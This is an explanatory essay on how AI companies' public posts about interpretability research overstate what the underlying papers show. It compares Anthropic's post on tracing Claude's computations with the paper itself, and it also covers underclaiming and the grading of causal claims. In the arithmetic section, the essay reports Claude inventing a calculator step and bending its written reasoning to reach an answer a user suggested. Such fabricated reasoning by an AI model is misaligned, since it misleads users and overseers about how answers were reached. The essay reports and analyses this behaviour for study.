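# Overclaiming in corporate interpretability communications and how readers can calibrate

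## What AI companies publish about the insides of their models

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Developers of large language models, the systems behind products such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, choose how a model learns but don't write the procedures it ends up using. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody can read the procedures directly from those numbers. Several AI companies employ teams to work out some of these procedures afterwards. A team usually publishes a long technical paper, and the company releases a short public article alongside it, called the companion post. Many people will read only the post or a headline about it, so it matters whether the post's claims go beyond what the experiments support.

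### Looking inside a model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It may have memorized the answer from a similar sentence in training, or it may have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital. Both processes would produce the same word, so readers can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

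To process the sentence, the model splits it into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The list for a single token can be pictured as a point, h, in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction or pattern in that space that researchers link to a concept, such as Texas. Individual neurons typically respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

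The easiest way to look for Texas in a model's activations is with a probe. A researcher collects activations from a few thousand sentences, some about places in Texas and some about places elsewhere, and fits a small classifier to tell them apart. The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and a positive result means "Texas". If the classifier also does well on new sentences, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They write that a plain probe identifies what someone can decode, and that it bears on mechanism only once researchers use its direction to alter the model's computation.

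A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of concepts. It is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ

Each f is a feature's direction, each z is its strength on this input, b is a constant, and training pushes nearly all the z's to zero. People, or other models, then look at the texts that activate a feature and name it. An SAE can show which patterns recur in the activations, but what they mean is a matter of interpretation, and the interpretation is sometimes generous. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE, a cross-layer transcoder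 with 30 million features, which is trained to stand in for some of the model's neurons.

To find out whether a feature matters to the answer, researchers have to interfere. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations. Ablation removes something, steering adds a chosen direction, and patching copies in activations from a different run. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual score for patching as a subtraction:

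effect of a component = F(run with the patch) − F(run without it)

Researchers can test how a component affects an answer by running the model on a sentence about Oakland, replacing that component's activations with those from a run on a sentence about Dallas, and measuring how much more strongly the model favours "Austin" over "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues intervened on groups of features. The model named the capitals of other states when they suppressed the "Dallas" group, and produced words that were not capitals when they suppressed the "say a capital" group. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Such interventions can show that certain activations affect an answer, on the prompts tested and with changes of that size. Barez and colleagues call this a much weaker claim than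 having identified the mechanism.

The mechanism would be a circuit, a set of connected internal components that together carry out a behaviour. The proposed circuit runs from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" together to Austin, alongside a shortcut. Lindsey and colleagues drew it as an "attribution graph", whose nodes are features and whose arrows are the features' effects on one another. The graph describes their transcoder-based replacement for Claude, so they treat it as a hypothesis about the real model and test it with the suppressions and swaps. A circuit study can show a route by which a model may reach its answer, but how well it does so depends on further checks. Two such checks, defined by Barez and colleagues, are whether a component is necessary, meaning the behaviour disappears without it, and whether it is sufficient, meaning the behaviour still occurs when only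 that component is active.

### The parts of a release

The Dallas experiment reached the public on 27 March 2025 in several forms, including two long papers by the researchers, one on the method and one on the findings. In the findings paper, Lindsey and colleagues thank 35 people for reading an early version, including scientists at Google DeepMind and Harvard as well as Anthropic's own staff. Most journal articles have fewer readers before publication. But the researchers were free to ignore any comment, and no editor could reject the paper.

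Anthropic published the companion post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the same day under the company's name. The post retells the Dallas experiment in a few sentences, lists some limits of the method, and ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs on the team. Communications staff help with this sort of text; the paper's acknowledgements thank Anthropic's communications team, and one member by name, for supporting "public scientific communication".

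Companies often release a short video and several social media posts with the article. These probably get the least checking, since a forty-word message has no room for a limitations section and nothing obliges the company to show it to an outsider first. Companies may also brief reporters ahead of time. *MIT Technology Review* ran a piece on the March 2025 work, and Stephen Downes pointed out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a web note with the same title as the paper, that the magazine's article was paywalled while the research was free, which made the company's account easier to access than the journalist's. Researchers sometimes join the arguments that follow publication. A thread on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reproduces a reply by Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, to a reader who objected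 to the post's remark that models learn to output one word at a time.

Some releases have more parts. Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models* (2026) with code, an interactive demonstration and commentaries from invited outsiders. Two of those outsiders, Dehaene and Naccache, also did some reviewing. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes several rounds of exchanges with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

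### Who publishes, and who reviews

Anthropic's researchers have run their own outlet, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, since December 2021. It publishes full papers, preliminary notes and frequent short updates, and continues a series that began in *Distill*, an online journal known for interactive articles. Distill (2021) went on hiatus in July of that year, when its editors were no longer sure that running a journal made more sense than encouraging authors to self-publish. The items on Anthropic's site differ greatly in weight. The team asks readers of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates August 2024* (2024) to treat its contents like a colleague's few minutes of remarks at a lab meeting. Quoting such an update as an established finding misrepresents it, whether or not its technical claims are correct.

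Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish work on their own websites and on preprint servers, where researchers post papers before or without peer review. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) used both sources to collect 80 safety papers from those two companies and Anthropic. It left out anything not published as a paper, which would include companion posts. Smaller firms publish in similar ways. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, on Goodfire's website, applies the method behind the Dallas graph to an easier task, completing a span of years with a plausible later year. Company researchers also write with outsiders. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), the field's joint agenda, has academics and staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire among its coauthors.

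Researchers widely cite papers from AI companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) credits Google DeepMind with 969 papers on generative AI and 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities in the comparison combined. OpenAI and Anthropic had only 64 and 62 papers, after an adjustment for shared authorship, but those are widely cited too.

Some company interpretability work goes through peer review, but it is hard to say how much. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability (the branch that studies internal mechanisms) across three venues in 2025, but it counts them by topic, regardless of where their authors work. Barez and colleagues colour-code every citation in their survey, using one colour for formally published work and another for preprints, technical reports and blog posts. They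 warn against reading the second colour as a sign of poor quality, since some of that work comes from leading organisations and may have had substantial internal review. Outsiders have little way of knowing how thorough that review was.

### Overclaims and their neighbours

An overclaim is a statement stronger than its reported evidence supports, whatever the author intended and whether or not the statement is true. If Anthropic had written, based only on the Dallas swap, that Claude always works through intermediate steps, that would have been an overclaim even if later work confirmed it.

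A result is false when the experiment gives the wrong answer because of a bug, a poorly chosen comparison or bad luck, even if it is described in measured words. Readers can find it hard to tell a false result from an overclaimed one. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that explained the same mechanism in a neural network and reached contradictory conclusions. A third paper then found that both were partly right, and that they couldn't be compared because of how each team had run its experiments. On that account, the problem was less in the measurements than in how much each team had concluded from them, and peer review had let both conclusions through.

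Most false results, and very likely most overclaims, are honest errors. The definition of an overclaim leaves out honesty because outsiders can seldom see what an author knew and meant. Readers also make mistakes. Anthropic states in its 2026 workspace post that its experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences, so anyone who thinks the company reported finding feelings in a chatbot has misread the post. It is still fair to question whether the post's vocabulary invited that misreading.

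A calibrated reader's confidence in a claim matches how often such claims turn out to be true. If the reader gives twenty claims an 80 per cent chance each, about sixteen should hold up. Learning the real rate in this field takes some work because, Lan and colleagues complain, many of the replications and counter-results are scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private correspondence.

### Underclaiming

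A reader who believes nothing that companies publish is also badly calibrated. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University and later at Anthropic, argued against colleagues who had reacted to hype by describing systems as worse than they were. He was writing about language technology in general.

One of Bowman's examples begins in 2017, when two researchers showed that small additions to a standard reading test made strong systems fail. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on one of the altered versions. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version, yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed the weaknesses of language models. None covered a model newer than summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, which dates from 2018. Emily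 Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that, in principle, training on the form of language alone cannot teach meaning, and later papers cited them as though they had measured poor performance on particular tasks. Another example is test sets that contain only questions a given system gets wrong. That system scores zero on them by construction, so its score is almost no evidence of what it can do.

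Bowman thinks it backfires when critics stress a system's limits in the hope of discouraging harmful deployment. An operator who sees the system work every day will stop trusting experts who say it can't, and will then ignore even their correct warnings about bias. He adds that if researchers play down current systems, society will prepare badly for stronger ones. This doesn't excuse hype, which he expects to be worst in industry publicity and the media.

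Bowman's cases concern what models can do, whereas interpretability papers make claims about what researchers can find out, but his argument still applies with some adjustment. Showing that one SAE fails at one task is evidence about that SAE, and dismissing the whole approach would take much more evidence. His rule of thumb for reporting a model's failures can be adapted to methods by stating what kind of method failed, whether it was well behind the state of the art, and whether someone designed the test to trick it.

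### Who gains from which mistake

Safety is a large part of how Anthropic presents itself, and its team page describes interpretability as a foundation for AI safety and a way to "better trust the models we build". An impressive finding supports that reputation. It also helps with recruitment, as the job notice at the foot of the Dallas post suggests. Investors have reason to prefer a company that seems to understand its product better than rivals understand theirs. Regulation matters too. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* treats the ability to explain a model's output in medicine, law or national security as a regulatory requirement as well as a scientific interest. A firm that appears to have the tools already is in a stronger position, whether it wants rules its competitors would struggle to meet or no new rules.

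Critics have their own interests. Debunking a result can win attention that confirming it would not, and a rival's reputation may rise when a famous method looks weak. Some critics are also affiliated with AI companies. Of the seven researchers who wrote the call for auditing by Lan and colleagues, four list Martian, an AI company, as their only affiliation.

These incentives are reasons to check a claim, but they are poor evidence of bad faith. Despite them, Lindsey and colleagues say in their paper's introduction that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they show are the successes.

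## Comparing the announcement with the paper

The first check on a public claim takes more patience than technical skill. The reader picks one claim and copies out its wording from the social media posts, the companion post, and the paper's abstract, body and limitations section. Working back from the limitations section to the social media posts, the reader marks where each qualifier disappears. Qualifiers include words like "sometimes", the number of prompts, the name of the model, and any admission that the method misses things. Short texts have to leave some of these out, but an omission matters when someone who reads only the social media posts would expect a result that nobody tested.

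The March 2025 release, which included the Dallas experiment, suits this exercise because both papers and the post are free to read. In the findings paper's one-sentence abstract, Lindsey and colleagues name their model and method but report no results, so their introduction serves as the summary.

### Planning a rhyme

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised until the last word and then picked one that rhymed. Or it might have settled on "rabbit" early and written towards it. The conclusion reads differently at each level of the release:

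| Part of the release | Wording |
|---|---|
| Post, opening list | Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead" |
| Post, poetry section | "Claude plans ahead" |
| Paper, introduction | The model "displays signs of forward planning" |
| Paper, poetry section | The model "often activates features" for possible last words before it writes the line |
| Paper, note to that sentence | The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they investigated |

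The post omits the paper's qualifiers "often" and "about half". Lindsey and colleagues offer two explanations for the other half of the poems: their transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. They can't tell which, so "Claude plans ahead" is well supported for some poems and unresolved for the rest. The phrase "many words" is also a generous description of a seven-word line.

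The evidence that the model planned its rhyme is better than a sceptic might expect. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they added a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote one ending in "green". The same change had no effect at any other position they tried. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed words in the middle of the line, which a last-minute choice of rhyme would not explain.

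The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases, although one line they display as a success ends in "hare", which is neither word. The experiment shows that the model will usually write towards a target it is given, but it can't show how often the model sets its own.

Critics can omit qualifiers too. In a project report on Manifund, a site for funding research, another team complained that Anthropic had offered one piece of evidence from one prompt. That complaint leaves out the 25 poems. Later work has retested the finding on other models, and *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in some models with only a billion parameters.

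### A space shared between languages

Anthropic writes in the post that Claude "sometimes thinks in a conceptual space that is shared between languages" and that this suggests "a kind of universal 'language of thought'". Anthropic hedges both claims, and the second would be too strong without the hedging.

In the main experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs, which keep the features with the most influence on the answer. Both counts are in a side note. The researchers also replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. The swap required up to six times the features' normal strength.

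A broader test used paragraphs on many topics, with translations by Claude. For each pair of languages, the researchers computed

overlap = features active in both texts ÷ features active in either text

and compared the result with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. They found that features in the middle layers were the most language-neutral, while those near the input and output were specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more between languages than a smaller model did. This is decent evidence for shared features, and it doesn't rest on one prompt.

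The post leaves out the role of English. In the paper, Lindsey and colleagues describe English as "mechanistically privileged" because the shared features often push more strongly towards English words, and other languages depend more on extra features that convert the output. A reader who remembers "universal" would not expect a default language. The communications team is not solely responsible for that word, since the paper's own discussion contains the phrase "universal mental language", preceded by "in a sense".

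Anthropic also writes in the post that the finding suggests Claude can learn something in one language and use it in another. This is a reasonable guess, but none of the multilingual experiments taught the model anything, so the claim is best read as a prediction.

### Arithmetic and the model's account of it

The model adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, another determines that its last digit is 5, and together they give 95. The evidence for these features is broad, since the researchers plotted their activity on 10,000 sums, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. When they asked the model to explain briefly how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

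The post says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategies, based on a single exchange in which it explained how it did arithmetic. The researchers traced the answer in that conversation and found the same arithmetic features at work, so the mismatch between Claude's explanation and its method is real, but one exchange can't show how common it is. The post and the paper both attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain arithmetic from people's explanations and learning to do arithmetic separately.

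A related claim in the post is that Claude will, "on occasion", make up an argument to agree with the user. This claim is based on three prompts. The first asked for the square root of 0.64, and the graph contained the step the model wrote down, taking the square root of 64. The second asked for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. In the third, the user suggested a final answer of 4. The model's next step was to multiply by 5, so it reported a cosine of 0.8, the number that would lead to 4. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the written reasoning ended at the new answer each time, but in the square-root problem the model kept to the correct result.

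In its post, Anthropic writes of the calculator case that its techniques "reveal no evidence at all of that calculation having occurred". Lindsey and colleagues also report no evidence, but they add that their method is incomplete and that they can't rule out computations they can't see. For instance, the model might lean towards values that cosines often take. The post omits this caveat and adds "at all". It keeps the description of the work as a "proof of concept", but leaves out the researchers' remarks that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find.

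### The limits, and where Anthropic put them

Before the tour of examples in its post, Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Anthropic also says that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words. This estimate is more pessimistic than the one in the paper, where Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, with further time for validation.

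The post says that the method captures only "a fraction" of the computation, but it omits that the method gave the researchers a satisfactory explanation for only about a quarter of prompts. A reader could therefore assume that the method partly explains any short prompt. The post also describes the tasks as "representative of ten crucial model behaviors", whereas the researchers call their cases "undoubtedly a biased sample" and treat them as existence proofs. "Representative" may only have meant "illustrative", but most readers will take it as a claim about how the tasks were sampled.

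The methods paper describes further limits that the post covers only with its remark about artifacts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's neurons with their transcoder and found that the most likely next token stayed the same about half the time. That figure is for a small 18-layer model, not Claude, on prompts where the small model was right but less than 80 per cent confident. For each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms so that the outputs match exactly, and they warn that matching outputs don't guarantee matching mechanisms. They also take as given the model's attention, which moves information between words, so the cosine graph can't show what made the model use the hint.

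The announcement and the paper differ most on safety. Anthropic writes that transparency into a model's mechanisms "allows us to check whether it's aligned with human values". Strictly, the sentence refers to transparency that the research may one day deliver, and elsewhere in the post the company says its methods might help "with future refinement". A quick reader will still think the check already exists. Lindsey and colleagues caution against exaggerating how ready their methods are for safety audits, and see a "very significant likelihood" that the present method would miss the computation that mattered. The post leaves out this estimate, which is the sentence from the paper it most needed to include.

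Sometimes the reader has no experiment to compare the claims with. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, summarises a podcast interview with Eric Ho, chief executive of the interpretability company Goodfire. According to the summary, Ho believes that the future of AI depends on understanding and shaping the inner workings of neural networks, and that interpretability is a basis for safer and more reliable systems. These are forecasts about a field, so no single experiment could support or refute them. Goodfire's replication of circuit tracing on one easy task supports a much narrower claim. Anthropic's post, whatever its faults, ties its claims to experiments that a reader can look up.

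### "Thoughts" and "mind"

The titles of the Anthropic post and the Sequoia interview refer to tracing "thoughts" and mapping a "mind". This wording assumes that the model has them, before the reader has seen any evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likewise writes of "figuring out what the models are thinking", with no quotation marks around "thinking".

The computer scientist Drew McDermott called this habit the "wishful mnemonic" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), where he mocked it along with other bad habits in his field. A programmer names part of a program UNDERSTAND or GOAL, and people then credit the program with understanding or goals, although nobody has shown that the part does what its name suggests. Jocelyn Ireson-Paine, in an appreciation of the paper, notes that McDermott admitted to the mistakes himself. Envisioning's glossary entry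 *wishful mnemonics* (2026) credits the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell with applying the term to recent reasoning models.

The same entry gives "G0034" as an example of a neutral name. Readers can test a loaded word by replacing it with G0034 and seeing how much of the claim the experiment still supports. The experiment supports "planning" well, because G0034 is active before the line begins, has a competing alternative, and when changed alters both the ending and the words leading up to it. That is most of what people mean by a plan. The support for "unaware" is much weaker. The experiment showed only that the model's description didn't match its mechanism, but the word also implies that there is an awareness from which something could be missing.

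The programmers McDermott criticized named code UNDERSTAND before they had evidence that the name fit. Interpretability researchers name a feature only after seeing what activates it, and the careful ones then test the name with interventions. Their labels therefore deserve more trust, though Lindsey and colleagues call their own short labels "very rough interpretations".

There is a good case for using mental words. A literal account of the rhyme experiment takes a paragraph, which many people who would read "Claude plans its rhymes" would skip. Mental words also help readers predict what the model will do. Readers told that the model has planned an ending will expect a different ending to need a different line, as the experiments found, whereas the label G0034 creates no such expectation. Refusing every mental word could also lead to the underclaiming that Bowman warned about. The rhyme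 experiment found a plan in the activations at the line break, which the model can draw on as it writes the rest of the line. Yet in one online discussion of the post, a reader who accepted "think" as a metaphor objected to "planning ahead" on the ground that a model has nowhere to keep a plan between words.

Quotation marks are a weaker defence. Anthropic's post puts them around "thinking" in the poetry section and around "in its head", but not around "think" in the opening paragraphs. In the paper, Lindsey and colleagues attach a note to "in its head", defining it as computation during one pass through the network rather than reasoning the model writes out. The post uses the phrase without the definition. The defence works for "plan", because using that word implies a prediction that could have failed. It is much harder to say what result would have led Anthropic to conclude that it had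 not traced a thought.

### What happened with health news

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) made this kind of comparison for medicine. It matched 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with their peer-reviewed papers and any national news coverage, 668 stories in all. Coders rated the strength of the claims in each text. For causal claims, they used a seven-point scale on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". A press release counted as exaggerated if it ranked higher on this scale than its paper.

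| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The researchers express the difference as an odds ratio. For causal claims, 81 per cent means odds of about 4.3 to 1 and 18 per cent means odds of about 0.22 to 1, so the odds of an exaggerated story were roughly 20 times higher after an exaggerated press release. For conclusions about humans, the odds ratio was 56, but with so few cases the plausible range was 15 to 211.

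Exaggeration made little difference to whether a press release got news coverage. Among press releases with causal claims, 57 per cent of the exaggerated ones got some coverage, compared with 50 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Caveats were rare, and the researchers found no sign that they deterred journalists. The researchers assign most of the responsibility to the scientists, who normally help draft a press release and approve it before publication.

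The study is observational, so a paper that invites exaggeration could have led the press officer and the journalist to overstate it in the same way independently, although other research suggests that press releases are journalists' main source. Press releases may also have improved since the study was published. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28 per cent of press releases overstated causes in 2014 and 13 per cent did in 2015, but cautions that other factors or natural fluctuation could explain the fall.

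The percentages come from health research at British universities, so they shouldn't be quoted as rates for AI companies. The types of exaggeration apply better to them. Drawing conclusions about Claude from its transcoder-based replacement is much like drawing conclusions about people from mice, and treating a successful probe as proof that a model uses the information the probe detects resembles treating a correlation as a cause. The finding about coverage is harder to apply because the Cardiff team measured only news, while companies also write for recruits, customers and investors.

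Sumner and colleagues compared press releases with peer-reviewed papers, and suspected that many of the papers were themselves exaggerated. A paper that a company publishes itself has passed fewer outside checks, so both the paper and a post that matches it word for word may overclaim.

### The "black box" statement

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent the US President a statement about AI policy, and later repeated part of it to the British Parliament. The firm said that supporters of safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that nobody can follow the logic behind their conclusions. It then claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

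The parliamentary version of the claim appears in the firm's submission to a House of Lords committee, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*. The firm argues that academics need open-source models because they can't afford to build large ones, and that overbearing regulation would give China the lead. The opacity of models is an awkward objection to that case, which is probably why the submission includes a sentence about interpretability. The firm did not specify the advancements, so a reader cannot trace the claim to a paper.

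Specialists rejected the statement at once. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website by critics of the AI industry, quotes Neel Nanda, who runs mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, as saying that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, conceded when pressed that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, one of more than a dozen outside signatories, called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread the text.

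People who agree that the statement was false disagree about where it came from. In May 2024 Stephen Casper, a researcher who had just scored his own predictions about Anthropic's latest interpretability paper, argued that the way the company promoted such work had real-world consequences, and suggested that this claim seemed to be one of them. Several readers thought that was unfair. They replied that Anthropic's team had been clear that interpretability was far from solved, and that Chris Olah had told the *New York Times* on the day of the release that "lots of other challenges" lay ahead. One reader accused the investors of lying outright. Another participant agreed that Olah's team was good at noting what remained to be done, but still wanted to know how people in government had come to believe the problem was solved. On this view, researchers should write sentences that are hard to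 misuse, even though the extra work is annoying and may not be worth it.

The dates favor Anthropic, because the wording that this last participant singled out, that sparse autoencoders "produce interpretable features for large models", comes from the May 2024 paper, published months after the firm wrote to the President. An Anthropic release from October 2023 came early enough to have played a part, but it concerned a small one-layer network, and no fair reading of that result supports the word "resolved". Enthusiastic publicity may have made the idea easier to believe, but without a citation nobody can show whether it did. The investors chose the word and sent it to two governments, though they had the means to ask an expert first. As far as the critics at If Anyone Builds It know, neither the firm nor any signatory has contacted either government to correct it.

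## Checking whether the wording fits the experiment

Next, readers can compare a paper's wording with its experiments. Any mismatch is usually in the verb. "Refusal is decodable from this layer", "changing this layer changes refusal" and "this layer encodes refusal" each need a different experiment, though they sound like the same finding.

### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, or whether two things occur together. The second is intervention, or whether changing one thing changes another. The third is counterfactual, or whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different if something else had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. The position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller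 and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on language models, using as its running example refusal, the way a chatbot turns down harmful requests.

At the level of association, researchers record a layer's activations, h, on many prompts, and note whether the model refused, y. They then check whether the activations help to predict refusal:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

If a probe predicts refusal well from a layer's activations, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. Claiming that the model represents refusal there requires more evidence, because some other concept in an earlier layer might be affecting both the activations and the refusal.

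At the level of intervention, the researchers overwrite the activations with values they have chosen, h′, leave the rest of the computation alone, and compare how often the model refuses:

p(y | do(h := h′)) compared with p(y)

The "do" means that the researchers set h instead of observing it. If the two rates differ, they can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

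A counterfactual question concerns a single event. For example, if a jailbreak got a harmful answer from a model, what change to the model's activations would have made it refuse that prompt? The answer applies only to that run. Joshi and colleagues say that answering such a question requires a causal model of how the network's parts depend on one another, so that researchers know what to hold fixed while they change one thing. Ordinary patching doesn't supply a causal model, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that most counterfactual claims in the field actually rest on interventions.

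The gap between the upper two levels may be smaller for language models than for people, because a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with a single activation changed, while a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues leave the question of when patching amounts to a counterfactual to future research.

They also wrote a codebook that assigns methods and words to the three levels. In condensed form, it gives readers a way to check a sentence:

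| Method | Level of evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Association | "is decodable from", "predicts" | "encodes", "represents" |
| Listing the texts that activate an SAE feature | Association | "activates on", "correlates with" | "represents" |
| Patching or ablation | Intervention | "changes", "causally affects", "mediates" | "the circuit", "is necessary for" |
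| Steering | Intervention | "changes", "can produce" | "controls" |
| Tests of necessity or uniqueness | Counterfactual | "encodes", "computes", "the circuit" | Claims about untested prompts or models |

On this scale, the Dallas experiment supports the sentence "replacing the Texas features with California features changes the answer to Sacramento". The level of some other words is debatable. Joshi and colleagues put "the circuit" at the third level because "the" implies there is only one. But elsewhere in the paper, they treat uniqueness as a separate problem that can arise at any level when the evidence doesn't rule out alternatives.

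Even "changes" is incomplete unless the researchers say how they made the change. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities and chose 12 influential neurons for each. Setting those neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to rephrased questions. But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the model's preference barely changed. Their values were nearly the same on every question, so they could carry little information about which capital to name. It is therefore true that zeroing these neurons weakens the answer, but the claim that they encode the capital has no support. The usual comparison with random neurons would not have revealed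 the difference.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues used their codebook to measure how often the wording of interpretability papers outruns the method. Their pilot study covers 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 read each paper under human oversight, extracted the claims, and gave each claim one level for its method and another for its wording. The score is a subtraction, with negative results counted as zero:

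gap = level of the wording − level of the method

One claim was conceptual and had no method to score, which left 185. Of these, 53.5 per cent had a gap (95 per cent interval about 44 to 63 per cent). Most were one level too high, typically a patching result described with words like "performs" or "the circuit". Two-level gaps made up 12.4 per cent of the scored claims, as when a probing result is described with "the model encodes".

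Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, at 53.3 per cent against 52.9 per cent, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain the strong wording. Differences between types of paper were larger:

| Type of paper | Papers | Average share of claims with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit discovery | 16 | 64% |
| Locating stored knowledge | 3 | 50% |
| Other | 19 | 47% |
| Evaluations and benchmarks | 5 | 45% |
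| Applied and production work | 7 | 35% |

Three of the five groups contain seven papers or fewer, so only the high figure for circuit discovery deserves much attention. But a plausible explanation for the low figure for applied work is that claims about how well a tool performs need no theory of what the model is doing inside. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes for monitoring models in production as an example of well-fitted wording. It makes claims of this kind, reporting that probes "may be promising" and that they "fail to generalise" in some cases.

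The headline figure is much less certain than its interval suggests, because the interval accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of annotator. When Joshi and colleagues gave the same claims and codebook to seven language models, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4 to 65.6 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.5 itself, the share was 41.9 per cent when it worked from a single fixed prompt instead of an interactive session. The seven models' agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. Humans checked only 43 of the claims, and 84 per cent of those needed no correction.

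The scoring was also strict. A claim worded "may encode" got the same level as one worded "encodes", and a qualification later in the paper didn't count. So the comparison of abstracts with the rest can't show whether abstracts hedge less. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that rested only on a conventional verb or on the word "the", the rate fell to 47.0 per cent, so they advise against relying on "roughly half". The papers came from conferences, workshops and preprint servers, so the rate describes a research field and can't be quoted as a rate for companies or for companion posts.

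Joshi and colleagues warn readers not to cite the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They describe an unnamed paper whose researchers claimed to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. The wording went beyond the method, but several groups have since replicated the findings. A gap means that a sentence suggests a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports, but the experiment may still be excellent.

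### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

An intervention supports a causal claim only if certain conditions hold. When patching a component changes a model's answer, researchers usually conclude that the component helps produce that answer in normal use. This conclusion holds only if the patch did not open a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use, and earlier research has shown that patches can open such routes. These conditions are called identification assumptions, a term from econometrics, where authors are expected to list them.

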